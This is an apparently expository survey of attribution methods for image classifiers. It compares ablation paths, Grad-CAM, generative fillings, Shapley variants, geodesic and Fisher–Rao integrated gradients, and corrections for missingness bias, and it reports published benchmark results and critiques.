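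On 1,000 images per dataset, the best variants scored 84.3 per cent on VOC07 and 49.3 per cent on COCO, compared with 90.5 and 57.1 per cent for Grad-CAM. The near-tie on COCO had become a gap of almost 8 points. Sagemüller and Verdier had picked the variants by their results on the first 100 images, which probably inflated the method's scores on that smaller sample. The benchmark also counts classes that are missing from a small sample as failures, so scores from the two sample sizes aren't strictly comparable. Fong and colleagues tested extremal perturbations on the full datasets with the same network and reported 88.9 and 56.5 per cent. Requiring the masks to form a path therefore doesn't seem to have helped locate objects.

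Simple retaining paths did much better in an earlier test on ImageNet photographs of bees, with the classifier EfficientNet. They scored 83 per cent, more than the other methods tested. On larger, mixed datasets, none of the settings tried kept the search stable. One likely reason is that a filter width can suit the typical size and texture of bees, but no single width suits both a distant cup and a bus that fills the frame. The classifier also changed between the two tests, which may account for part of the drop.

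A perfect score in the pointing game wouldn't establish faithfulness, because a program that located the objects without using the classifier would also get one. The game also uses only the heatmap's highest-valued pixel, so a heatmap can score a hit with its maximum on the object and the rest of its values spread over the background. Sagemüller and Verdier use the game mainly to compare versions of their method, and they warn that the best-scoring settings don't necessarily give the best attributions.

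### Whether the method is faithful by construction

Sagemüller and Verdier call their method "by construction faithful" because every point on a path corresponds to a concrete input whose result anyone can inspect. They suggest that it may even miss more often because it is more sensitive to unstable behaviour in the classifier.

Their own table makes this hard to accept as a general explanation. Every row used the same ResNet-50, yet adding the window raised the score from 52.4 to 76.4 per cent. The extra misses without the window therefore came from the attribution method, not from anything unusual in the classifier.

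The claim about inspection is correct if it is only about the classifier's responses. A probability of 0.95 for an altered image is a fact about the classifier. But the explanation is supposed to be about the original photograph, and the classifier may give the same answer to both images for different reasons. Sagemüller and Verdier acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that a high score indicates important features only if the classifier keeps its answer for the same reasons as before. They add that nobody can verify this for a black box and that in general it isn't true.

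The quirky four-region classifier shows the limits of inspection. On the path D, B, A, C, it still answers "dog" at t = 0.75 because of its quirk, when only C is left. If A holds the dog's head, someone inspecting the path would notice that the head is gone and become suspicious. However, they would be just as suspicious of a classifier that really recognises huskies by the snow, even though the path is right in that case.

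Checking the original photograph helps, because removing C alone from it changes nothing. But this check fails when the evidence is redundant. If either A or B is enough for "dog", removing A alone also changes nothing, even though the classifier may well be using it. Determining whether it is requires evidence from inside the network.

Inspection is least likely to reveal a problem when the images look right. If the path keeps the dog's head until the end and the classifier keeps predicting "dog", nobody has a reason to look further, even if the prediction depends partly on the outline of the mask.

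Fong and Vedaldi's definition sets a more demanding standard because it treats an explanation as a rule for predicting the classifier's responses. A path with 20 masks correctly records the responses to those masks, but under this definition it must also predict responses to masks that the search never tried, such as the same masks shifted by a few pixels or a region drawn by hand. No way of constructing the path guarantees that these predictions are right, so they have to be tested.

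### Pairing the method with Grad-CAM

Sagemüller and Verdier suggest that their method is perhaps best used with another, such as Grad-CAM, which is fast and stable but offers no way to assess its faithfulness. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a late layer, each of which shows where in the image the network detects some pattern. It multiplies each map by a single weight, the average gradient of the class score over that map, then adds the maps together and sets negative values to zero.

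The single weight can cause errors. Suppose a feature map has an activity of 1 in both the top and the bottom half of the image, but the later layers read only the top half. The gradient might be 0.8 at the top and 0 at the bottom, which averages to 0.4. Grad-CAM then gives both halves an importance of 0.4, even though the bottom half can't affect the answer.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network in which this must happen if it can happen at all. They took a version of the VGG16 network and permanently set to zero the weights applied to the lower part of its last feature maps, so the bottom 24 per cent of the image had no influence on the output. The network still had the right class among its top five guesses for 87.0 per cent of the ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 90.4 per cent without the restriction.

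They then made images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible strip. Seven of the eight methods they tested, all relatives of Grad-CAM, highlighted the strip to some extent. The exception was HiResCAM, which multiplies each position by its own gradient. On a scale from 0 to 100, Grad-CAM scored 22.7 on one set of images and 21.6 on the other.

The measure divides the square root of the summed squares inside the strip by the same quantity for the whole image, so a uniform heatmap would score 49. A score of 22.7 means that the strip held about 5 per cent of the summed squares, not 22.7 per cent of the heatmap. The error is real but moderate for Grad-CAM, and much worse for EigenCAM, which scored 51.7 and 55.8.

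The finding also doesn't transfer directly to the ResNet-50 that Sagemüller and Verdier used. ResNet-50 averages each of its last feature maps over the whole image before the final layer, so the gradient of the class score is the same at every position in a map. If Grad-CAM uses these maps, no gradient information is lost by giving each map a single weight. But for networks like VGG16, users can't assume that Grad-CAM's stable heatmaps are correct.

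A removal test would have exposed the error, since no change to the invisible strip can alter the output. The two methods can therefore be combined by using Grad-CAM to propose a region and then replacing that region to see whether the classifier's output changes. If the output stays the same, the region wasn't necessary for the answer. If it changes, the cause could be either the lost content or the unnatural image created by the replacement.

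### Masks over features instead of pixels

Smooth masks also locate the relevant region only roughly and let in irrelevant textures and background next to it, according to *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022). The paper introduces ShearletX, which describes the image as a sum of small wave patterns of different sizes and directions and masks those instead of pixels. Such a mask can remove the fine texture of grass and keep the long edge of a fence in the same place. The paper also proposes a "hallucination score", which measures how many edges an explanation contains that the original image does not. Unlike the pointing game, this score can check for artificial edges directly.

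In his doctoral thesis, *Paths towards reliable explainability*, Sagemüller (2024) takes a related step by basing an attribution on SIFT features. SIFT is an older technique that picks out distinctive points in an image and describes the local pattern around each at its own scale and orientation. He claims in the abstract that this approach overcomes some of the technical difficulties of existing methods and that the information is arguably more useful than a heatmap of locations, but he gives no test results there. A zebra illustrates the potential advantage, since a heatmap over the animal's flank can't show whether the classifier used the stripes or the outline of the body. But an image of a zebra with its stripes removed is still artificial, and the classifier's response to it needs the same scrutiny as its response to a blurred patch.

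## The case for keeping the path near natural images

Smooth masks avoid specks and sharp edges, but a photograph with a large blurred patch is still unlike anything in the training data. On one view, an explanation should not use the classifier's responses to such images. Training fits the classifier to natural images, so its outputs elsewhere are extrapolations. Similarly, a growth curve fitted to children's heights will give a height for a sixty-year-old, but that height depends more on the curve's formula than on anything about people.

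Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, change the question to suit this view. Fong and Vedaldi look for the region whose replacement by a blur changes the output most. Chang and colleagues look for the region whose replacement by plausible alternative content does so. They define the output without a region r as the average output over all the ways of completing the rest of the picture, weighted by how likely each one is:

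p(c | x₋ᵣ) = E[p(c | x₋ᵣ, x̂ᵣ)], with x̂ᵣ drawn from p(xᵣ | x₋ᵣ)

Here c is the class, x₋ᵣ is the image outside the region, and x̂ᵣ is the new content. Suppose someone cuts the bee out of a photograph of a flower. Perhaps 70 per cent of the plausible completions show bare petals, 20 per cent another bee and 10 per cent a beetle. If the classifier gives these three kinds of completion "bee" probabilities of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.1, the weighted average is 0.235.

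Nobody knows the true distribution of completions, so a program has to estimate it.

### Filling the gap with generated content

FIDO, the method of Chang and colleagues, uses a generative model to estimate what counts as a natural image. They prefer the Contextual Attention GAN, a pre-trained network that fills in missing parts of photographs. "Near natural images" therefore means near the completions this network produces.

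The search adjusts one number per pixel, the probability of replacing that pixel. In each round, the program draws several random masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps, and runs the classifier. Every pixel in a drawn mask is either present or missing, which suits a generator that needs to know which pixels it has to invent. With s = log(p/(1 − p)) for a class probability p, the two objectives to minimise are the averages over the random masks of

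- deletion: s + λ × (number of pixels replaced)
- preservation: −s + λ × (number of pixels kept)

These are Fong and Vedaldi's two games with a different score and a different filling. The search uses 300 batches of masks and takes about a minute per photograph on one graphics card.

Chang and colleagues found more artefacts with the deletion objective, which they suspect is too easy to satisfy because raising the probability of any of the other 999 classes is enough. For the preservation objective, they compared six fillings: the average colour of the training data, blur, random colours, the local average of the surrounding pixels, and two generative networks. On 1,971 ImageNet photographs, the Contextual Attention GAN left the smallest share of highlighted pixels outside the box around the object. Like the pointing game, this measure penalises heatmaps that correctly show a classifier using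 the background.

Chang and colleagues also removed pixels in order of importance from 1,533 photographs, filling the gaps with the same GAN. Heatmaps made with the GAN needed the fewest pixels removed to lower the score by a given amount. They acknowledge that using one network for both the search and the test could explain this. But heatmaps made with local averages or the other generative network also needed fewer pixels removed than those made with blur or random colours, and none of these four methods used the GAN to make its heatmaps.

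FIDO also uses smoothing. By default it adjusts a 56 by 56 grid of probabilities and penalises differences between neighbours, so realistic filling alone was evidently not enough to keep the masks orderly.

### Shapley values with plausible completions

Shapley values come from the theory of dividing a shared gain among players. For a classifier, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all orders of adding the features. Computing it requires an output v(S) for every subset S of known features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives two main definitions of v(S). The marginal value fills in the missing features from other examples, regardless of the known ones. The conditional value averages the output only over inputs that agree with the known features. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if the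 features are independent, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) objects to the marginal version because it splices unrelated examples together. For handwritten digits, the marginal version produces images that mix the strokes of different digits. The paper proposes two ways to estimate the conditional values instead. One trains a generative model to complete the input from any subset of its features. The other trains a model to predict v(S) directly.

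A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Take the classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow, and let it output 1 for "wolf" if it detects snow and 0 otherwise. Half of the photographs in its dataset show wolves, always in snow, and the other half show huskies, never in snow. For a photograph of a wolf, the values are:

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
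|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Animal only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Snow only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal Shapley values are 0 for the animal and 0.5 for the snow. The conditional values are 0.25 each, because knowing the animal is a wolf is enough to infer the snow.

Estimating these averages is the main difficulty, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) identifies it as the disadvantage of the conditional version compared with the marginal one. An image cut into 49 patches has about 560 trillion subsets, so a program can only sample them. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) works with a shorter description of the image. It trains a generator on radar images and a second network that converts each image into the generator's internal code.

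### Guided and blurred paths

Ordinary Integrated Gradients passes through the same half-faded blends as the straight ablation path. Two variants change the path without using a learned model of the data.

Guided Integrated Gradients (Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) moves the pixels with small gradients from the baseline to the photograph first. This order avoids some of the steep, noisy regions, but it depends only on the classifier, so nothing keeps the images along the path natural. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) warn that the path may stray into adversarial regions because it departs so far from the straight line.

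Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a fully blurred copy of the image and sharpens it step by step. The intermediate images look like out-of-focus photographs, which differ only mildly from natural images unless the blur is strong. Zaher and colleagues object that the blurring can remove fine detail from the attribution.

### Paths along a learned manifold

Zaher and colleagues learn the manifold with a variational autoencoder, whose decoder turns short codes into images. Any curve through the codes gives a sequence of decoded images. Their method looks for the shortest curve, called a geodesic, measuring length by how much the decoded image changes rather than how far the code moves. The geodesic therefore tends to go around regions where the image changes quickly as the code moves. The method then integrates the classifier's gradients along the decoded images.

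Zaher and colleagues also wanted the explanation to resist attacks in which someone alters a photograph imperceptibly so that its class stays the same but its heatmap imitates that of a different image. They report that following the geodesic made these attacks substantially harder and gave cleaner heatmaps.

Using an autoencoder to keep the path near natural images requires training the autoencoder and then training the classifier on its reconstructions. Training on reconstructions brings the images on the path closer to the classifier's training data, but it also produces a different classifier from the one a developer may want to explain.

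Denoising Diffusion Path, a 2024 method by Lei and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025), the method builds its path in pieces so that the intermediate images stay near the training distribution. It explains the classifier without retraining it on reconstructions but needs a diffusion model suited to the data.

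### Geodesics from the classifier's gradients

Salek and Enguehard use no generative model. Their method, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, measures distance by how strongly the classifier responds. If f is the output and γ(t) the path, the length is

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ |∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t)| dt

The integrand is the rate at which the output changes along the path, so L adds up all the output's rises and falls. Here "near" describes closeness in the classifier's response, not resemblance to photographs.

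Salek and Enguehard illustrate the method with two interlocking crescents of points in a plane (half-moons). A small network learns to tell the upper crescent from the lower one, and its output is almost flat except at the boundary. The baseline is the point (−0.5, −0.5), where the output is near zero. All points well inside the upper crescent have nearly the same output, so Salek and Enguehard expect their attributions to have similar total sizes. But Integrated Gradients gives some of these points a large positive value for one coordinate and a large negative value for the other. The straight lines from the baseline to these points run mostly through the steep boundary region.

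In a simplified version with a straight boundary, let the two coordinates be u and v. The output is 0 where v is at most u, rises steadily to 1 as v − u goes from 0 to 0.1, and stays at 1 beyond that. The baseline is (0, 0).

| Point | Path | Attribution of u | Attribution of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | straight | −0.33 | 1.33 |
| (2, 2.1) | straight | −20 | 21 |
| (2, 2.1) | via (−0.05, 0.05) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

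The straight path to (2, 2.1) climbs the slope at a very shallow angle, so the two coordinates make large, opposing contributions along the whole path. The detour crosses the slope at right angles and then continues over the plateau, where the function is constant.

The detour is no shorter under the formula for L, though. The output rises steadily from 0 to 1 on both paths to (2, 2.1), so both have length 1. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics are not unique in flat regions, but this tie arises on the slope. Their algorithm breaks the tie because it multiplies the full size of the gradient by the distance travelled, which gives the straight path a length of 41 and the detour a length of 1. To find the shortest path, the algorithm connects each sampled point to its 15 nearest neighbours and runs a standard route-finding program on the resulting network.

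They also claim to prove that the absolute attributions add up to the change in output exactly when the path is a geodesic. This can't hold in general. If the output is u − v, every path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) correctly attributes 2 to u and −1 to v. The absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by 1.

To test the method on half-moons, they ranked the points by total attribution and measured what share of the top half the network assigned to the upper crescent. Averaged over noise levels, this share was 89 per cent for their method, 87 per cent for occlusion (which replaces one feature at a time), 81 per cent for Integrated Gradients, 60 per cent for the guided version and 50 per cent for random ranking.

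Photographs have too many dimensions for this algorithm, so Salek and Enguehard start with the straight path and bend it away from steep regions, with a penalty for moving too far from the line. They call this a heuristic because it does not minimise L. They used it to explain a ConvNext network's classifications of 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC 2012 dataset, with a black baseline. Masking the pixels that their method ranked highest lowered the class probability by 0.27 on their summary measure, compared with 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and 0.16 for a random ranking. On a similar measure based on log-odds, their method scored 1.44 and the next best method scored 1.28. They report no confidence intervals. Their method took about 14 minutes per photograph, compared with one second for Integrated Gradients.

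### FRInGe: a path through predictions

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the path in the space of the classifier's predictions, from the prediction for the photograph to the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. This endpoint is neutral by definition, so there is no need to choose a neutral image.

The route between the two predictions is a geodesic of the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard distance between probability distributions. Taking the square root of every probability turns each distribution into a point on a sphere, where the route is the shortest arc between the two points. With two classes, the path from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) covers 45 degrees, so its midpoint is at 22.5 degrees, where the probabilities are about 0.85 and 0.15. Averaging the probabilities directly would give 0.75 and 0.25.

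The program then looks for images that produce these predictions. Starting from the photograph, it repeatedly makes a small change that brings the prediction closer to the next point on the route. It limits how far the prediction and the image may move in one step, penalises rough changes, and removes roughness from the image itself. It then integrates the gradients of the class logit along the images it has passed through. On an H100 graphics card, this took 44 to 319 seconds per photograph, depending on the network, or 5 to 22 times as long as Integrated Gradients with 300 steps.

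Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks, using about 1,000 photographs. Their favoured measure, magnitude-aligned insertion, also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the classifier's response. If the restored pixels bring back 60 per cent of the class probability but hold 90 per cent of the total attribution, the score at that step is 0.6 minus the gap of 0.3. FRInGe had the highest average on five of the six networks. These are some of the results for ResNet-50:

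| Method | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Magnitude-aligned insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 | 0.226 | 0.516 |
| Manifold | 0.491 | 0.238 | 0.527 |
| Guided | 0.527 | 0.183 | 0.551 |
| Geodesic | 0.527 | 0.159 | 0.523 |
| FRInGe | 0.581 | 0.161 | 0.648 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.582 | 0.144 | 0.562 |
| Blur | 0.621 | 0.128 | 0.619 |

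Blur Integrated Gradients had the best insertion and deletion areas on all six networks. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that this is partly because the tests, like the method, replaced pixels with blurred ones. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the photograph. It has no path and no mechanism for keeping its images natural, but it did about as well as FRInGe on insertion and better on deletion.

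The geodesic method beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on insertion and deletion for all six networks, which supports the result of Salek and Enguehard's smaller test. The manifold method, the only one in the table that follows a learned model of the data, had worse deletion areas than Integrated Gradients on all six. This is weak evidence against the manifold method, because Martino and Tschiatschek ran a simplified version with a ready-made autoencoder and did not retrain the classifiers.

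Ablation tests in the FRInGe paper show that the method owes much of its success to smoothing. Without the two smoothness terms, the insertion area for ResNet-50 fell from 0.581 to 0.403, below ordinary Integrated Gradients. A simpler version, which used neither smoothing nor the Fisher–Rao metric to choose its steps, scored 0.415 for ResNet-50 and beat the unsmoothed Fisher–Rao version on insertion for all six networks. Each version had its own tuned settings, so the comparison does not isolate the metric exactly, but the metric clearly didn't produce the gain alone. The settings were also tuned on some of the test photographs, partly for insertion and deletion scores.

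### Objections to the remedies

A path based on the classifier does not necessarily pass through natural images. The geodesic method favours regions where the output is flat, and these may include unrecognisable images like those of Nguyen and colleagues. Salek and Enguehard warn that too strong a penalty on steep regions can move the path far from meaningful images.

FRInGe has the opposite problem, because its images can look too much like the original. In one ResNet-18 example without smoothing, the prediction became much less certain while the photograph looked almost the same. The changes were fine specks, like those in adversarial masks. With smoothing, the changes were concentrated on parts of the object, but this example doesn't establish that the images were natural.

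Salek and Enguehard defend the classifier-based path by arguing that an attribution should show what the model does, including its biases. They say that forcing a path to follow the data may hide biases specific to the model.

The wolf classifier shows how this could happen with generated content. A generator trained on the same photographs would have learned that wolves stand in snow. If FIDO kept only the animal and removed the snow, the generator would paint the snow back, and the classifier would still answer "wolf". A search for the smallest sufficient region might therefore highlight the wolf, although the classifier doesn't use it. The heatmap would look sensible and hide the fault from the developer, whereas a plain grey background might have exposed it.

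The attribution depends on the generator and its training data as well as on the classifier. A generator trained on images of wolves on grass would sometimes fill in grass, which would change the classifier's output. A user who sees only the heatmap can't tell whether the result is due to the classifier or the generator.

A similar problem arises when part of an object remains. If a photograph shows a dog's body without its head, the most plausible completion adds a head. The classifier's output then hardly changes, even if the classifier looks only at the head. Proponents can reply that this is the right answer to their question, since the body already implies a head. In practice, generators do not always restore the object. When Chang and colleagues removed a goose's head and body by hand from the region that FIDO had kept, the score fell even though the GAN filled the gap.

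*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that existing generative fillings constrain the result too much. It keeps FIDO's search but fills the gaps with knockoffs, which are artificial features used in statistics that have the same correlations as the originals but no additional information about the outcome.

### True to the model or true to the data

These objections stem from a disagreement about what an attribution should describe. In the wolf example, the marginal Shapley values credit only the snow that the classifier uses, so they are true to the model. The conditional values also credit the animal because it predicts the snow, which makes them true to the data.

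*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues from two real datasets that the right choice depends on the application. A developer checking whether the wolf classifier will fail on grass needs to know that it ignores the animal. A biologist using a classifier to find which parts of a leaf carry information about a disease cares less about which of two equally informative parts the network used.

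*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third definition, based on what would happen if someone set a feature to a given value. The resulting values depend on why the features are correlated. For a linear model with two features, the causal values equal the marginal ones if a common cause produces the correlation, and the symmetric conditional ones if each feature influences the other. Wolves and snow occur together because of the cold climate, so the causal values would be 0 for the animal and 0.5 for the snow.

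*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy and compares results under both definitions on US census data.

Ablation paths are meant to show why a classifier gave a particular answer, which is a question about the model. This favours the marginal approach, but that approach has to use the classifier's responses to combinations outside the data, such as wolves on grass. The opposing view dismisses these responses as extrapolation, but they matter if the classifier will meet such images in use. A generator that varies the background more widely than the dataset does could produce a wolf on grass, which is a natural image missing from the dataset, without producing unnatural images such as a wolf on a grey rectangle.

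### Applying the remedies to mask paths

Generated content fits a monotone path quite well, because the generator can complete whatever is missing at each step. The retaining score becomes the average class probability over the path and the random completions. The generated content would have to change along the path, because a completion that suits a small gap may not suit a larger one. The masks would still be monotone, but the images would not move steadily towards one baseline. The masks would also have to be binary. FIDO achieves this by drawing them at random, and Møller and colleagues do so by ranking the pixels. A search of the usual size would need about 1,000 completions per photograph, even with only one per mask.

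The removal test of Chang and colleagues already follows such a path, since it removes pixels in order of importance and fills them in with the GAN. But the test only scores a finished heatmap. FIDO itself searches over replacement probabilities, which don't specify a sequence of removals.

The beginning of such a path could be uninformative, because a good generator can restore almost the whole photograph when only a few scattered pixels are missing. Even the simple filling method used by Trędowicz and colleagues could reconstruct much of a photograph from a random tenth of its pixels. Requiring the path to remove connected regions would make reconstruction harder.

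Conditional values v(S) can also be used to score a path that removes one region at a time. The path's retaining score is then the average of v(S) along it. Shapley values average the changes in v(S) over all removal orders, whereas the ablation-path method selects the order with the best score.

Researchers have already tried progressive blurring as a remedy on mask paths, in the variable-blur versions by Singh and Namboodiri and by Sagemüller and Verdier. The guided method moves pixels in stages from the baseline to the photograph, so it could supply a starting order for a search. Reversing its path would remove the pixels with large gradients first, which might suit a search for a path along which the classifier stops predicting the class.

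The manifold, diffusion, geodesic and FRInGe paths don't translate in this way, because they can change a pixel's value in any direction and change it back later. This helps with Salek and Enguehard's photograph of black jets, since a bent path can brighten the black pixels that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline ignores. An ablation path with the same baseline could never change those pixels. But if pixels can change and then change back, there is no order of removal to read as an explanation. These methods could at most provide the baseline for an ablation path or a penalty on unnatural images. Even with a natural baseline, the blends between it and the original image would still be unnatural.

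## The case for adapting the classifier to missing regions

Developers can adapt the classifier to incomplete images instead of making the altered images look natural. Proponents of this approach argue that the failures come from how the classifier was trained, which smoother masks and more natural fillings don't change. A person who sees a black square on a photograph assumes it is covering something and judges the rest of the picture. A classifier trained only on complete photographs has had no examples in which black meant "unknown", so it treats the square as evidence like any other part of the image.

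### Missingness bias

Sridhar and colleagues measure the problem by comparing how often a classifier predicts each class for complete and for incomplete images:

MissingnessBias(f) = D_KL( E[Class(f(x′))] ‖ E[Class(f(x))] )

Here x is a complete image, and x′ is a copy that lacks each feature with a fixed probability. Class(f(x)) is a list with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other. Its average over a dataset, written E, is therefore the share of images the classifier assigns to each class. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p′ log(p′/p) over the classes, where p′ is a class's share among the incomplete images and p is its share among the complete ones.

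Suppose a classifier labels half of a set of brain scans "tumour" and the other half "healthy". After random patches of the scans turn black, it labels 10 per cent "tumour" and 90 per cent "healthy". The bias is 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. If the shares had stayed at half and half, the bias would be zero, even if every scan had changed its label.

The formula also counts every shift as bias, but some shifts are reasonable because a scan with a hidden tumour does look healthy. Sridhar and colleagues left the central patches, where tumours are most likely, uncovered, and the predictions still drifted towards "healthy". This partly rules out hidden tumours as the explanation.

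### Black patches and convolutional networks

The term "missingness bias" comes from Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed the patches at random, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they blacked out the removed patches, because such networks slide small filters across the image and need a value at every position.

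As patches of the image were blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class, as measured by distance in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. The model classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave similar results, so robustness to small changes did not prevent the bias.

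These masks are harsher than those on most ablation paths. Jain and colleagues found less bias with a blurred filling or very large patches. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all amounts of removal, was 18.1 per cent when they blacked out patches at random and 34.0 per cent when they blacked out the most salient patches first. They attribute this gap to scattered black squares looking like a crossword, whereas the most salient patches usually form a connected area. A smooth path to a blurred baseline avoids the crossword pattern, but blurring reduced the bias without eliminating it.

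### Dropping a transformer's tokens

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and converts each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers exchange information between tokens and accept any number of them, so a program can remove a patch by deleting its token before those layers run. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, and the program doesn't have to fill the missing region. If a mask covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the whole token, which removes slightly more than the mask specifies.

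With this method, the small transformer ViT-S kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing. When the prediction did change, it was usually to a related class, such as from flatworm to sea slug. ViT-S also had much less bias than ResNet-50 when Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead of dropping tokens, so part of the improvement comes from the network itself, though dropping tokens worked better still. The classifier that Sridhar and colleagues misled with black patches on brain scans was also a vision transformer, so using a transformer is not always enough.

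Jain and colleagues then tested how the bias affects LIME, an attribution method that removes patches at random. For each photograph, they ran the network on 1,000 versions with different patches removed, then fitted a linear model that predicts the class logit from which patches are present. Each patch's weight in the linear model is its attribution. They repeated this with eight colours for filling the removed patches. For ResNet-50, the sets of top patches from two different colours agreed hardly more than random sets. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, the sets agreed perfectly, but this isn't evidence that the attributions are faithful, because dropping tokens doesn't involve a filling colour.

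A more informative test removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. Jain and colleagues compared four rankings: the network's own LIME ranking, one from the same architecture with different random starting weights, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four changed predictions at about the same rate. Black patches changed ResNet-50's predictions wherever they were, so this result doesn't show that its own ranking was wrong. On ViT-S, the network's own ranking changed the most predictions, followed by the one from the same architecture with different starting weights. The ResNet-50 ranking and the random one had little effect.

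### Training with masked inputs

The most direct way to adapt a classifier to missing regions is to train it on images with regions missing. Jain and colleagues removed a random half of the patches from the training photographs, kept the labels, and trained as usual. Training a ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on four V100 graphics cards. The retrained network kept its predictions with many more patches removed, and its own LIME ranking now beat the other three. The same training hardly changed how ViT-S responded to dropped tokens, so they consider it unnecessary for transformers.

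The main objection is that the retrained network is a different model. When the classifier that answers "wolf" whenever it detects snow is retrained with masks, the snow is hidden in many photographs labelled "wolf", which rewards the network for learning to recognise the animal. A heatmap for the retrained network might then highlight the wolf's face, and the developer would not discover that the original network does not use it. Conditional Shapley values can mislead the developer in the same way.

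Even after training with masks, a classifier can also get information from a mask's outline, since a mask that exactly covers a pair of sunglasses has the shape of sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 whose training had included grey patches. It was very robust to grey filling, but still seemed to use the mask's outline for some classes, such as sunglasses and megalith.

### Masking every layer

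Balasubramanian and Feizi's own remedy, layer masking, keeps the weights fixed and changes how a convolutional network processes an incomplete image. The mask marks each position as visible or missing, with nothing in between. At each convolutional or pooling layer, the program does the following:

1. It sets the missing positions to zero, then fills those next to the visible region with the average of their visible neighbours. It repeats this, one ring at a time, until the border is as wide as the layer's filter.
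2. It applies the layer with its original weights.
3. It updates the mask for the next layer. An output position counts as visible if at least one of the inputs under the filter was visible.

Near its output, ResNet-50 averages each feature map over all positions in the image. Layer masking divides this average by the fraction of positions that are visible, so that missing positions don't lower it. For example, if a feature has an activation of 1 at 20 visible positions out of 49 and 0 at the missing ones, the ordinary average is 0.41, and dividing by 20/49 restores it to 1.

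The invented border prevents the artificial edges that zeros would create next to the visible region, which edge-detecting filters respond to strongly. Leaving the missing positions at zero cut average accuracy from 56.0 to 45.0 per cent, barely above the 44.0 per cent for plain grey filling, so most of the benefit depends on the border. The method still fills in missing content, but it uses the visible surroundings and repeats the filling at each layer.

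With layer masking, ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy stayed above 70 per cent when up to half of the image was missing in random patches. Averaged over all amounts of random removal, its accuracy was 57.7 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent for grey filling and 18.1 per cent for black. But on the ResNet-50 trained with grey patches, grey filling reached 72.3 per cent and layer masking 60.5 per cent. Layer masking may therefore be of little use for a network already trained with one kind of filling.

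To test whether a mask's outline reveals the object, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the object in each photograph exactly. They then cut the same mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. Of the methods compared, layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the rearranged one. The low accuracy is the clearer evidence that layer masking hides the outline, because a network given neither the object nor its outline has less information for classifying the image. The high accuracy may only mean that layer masking makes better use of the exposed parts of the object.

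Layer masking also improved LIME on 512 photographs. It produced the best patch rankings even though the test removed patches by grey filling, one of the methods it was compared with. Replacing the 20 top-ranked patches with grey reduced accuracy to 33.4 per cent for rankings from layer masking, 60.9 per cent for those from grey filling and 70.1 per cent for those from black filling.

### Correcting only the outputs

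MCal, the correction of Sridhar and colleagues, changes nothing inside the network. It takes the logits z and replaces them with

R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a table of weights that mixes the logits of the different classes and b adds a constant to each. To fit W and b, the program removes random patches from a set of images and records the logits for every complete image x and its incomplete copy x′. It then minimises the average of

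CrossEntropy[R(f(x′)), Class(f(x))]

which is low when the corrected output for the incomplete copy gives a high probability to the class predicted for the complete image. No human labels are necessary, because the target is the classifier's own prediction.

Suppose a scan with a visible tumour and some black patches has logits of 1.0 for "tumour" and 1.8 for "healthy", so the probability of "tumour" is 0.31. Adding 1.5 to the "tumour" logit for every scan raises this probability to 0.67. A healthy scan with the same patches missing might have logits of −1.0 and 1.8, and it would still be classified as "healthy" after the correction. If the black patches had given both scans the same logits, no correction of this kind could give them different classifications.

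Fitting the correction is a convex problem, so a search can't get stuck in a poor local solution. With four classes, the correction has only 20 numbers to fit, which took at most five seconds in timed runs. Since the bias grows with the amount removed, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each amount. For images they used sixteen, from nothing removed to 15/16 of the patches.

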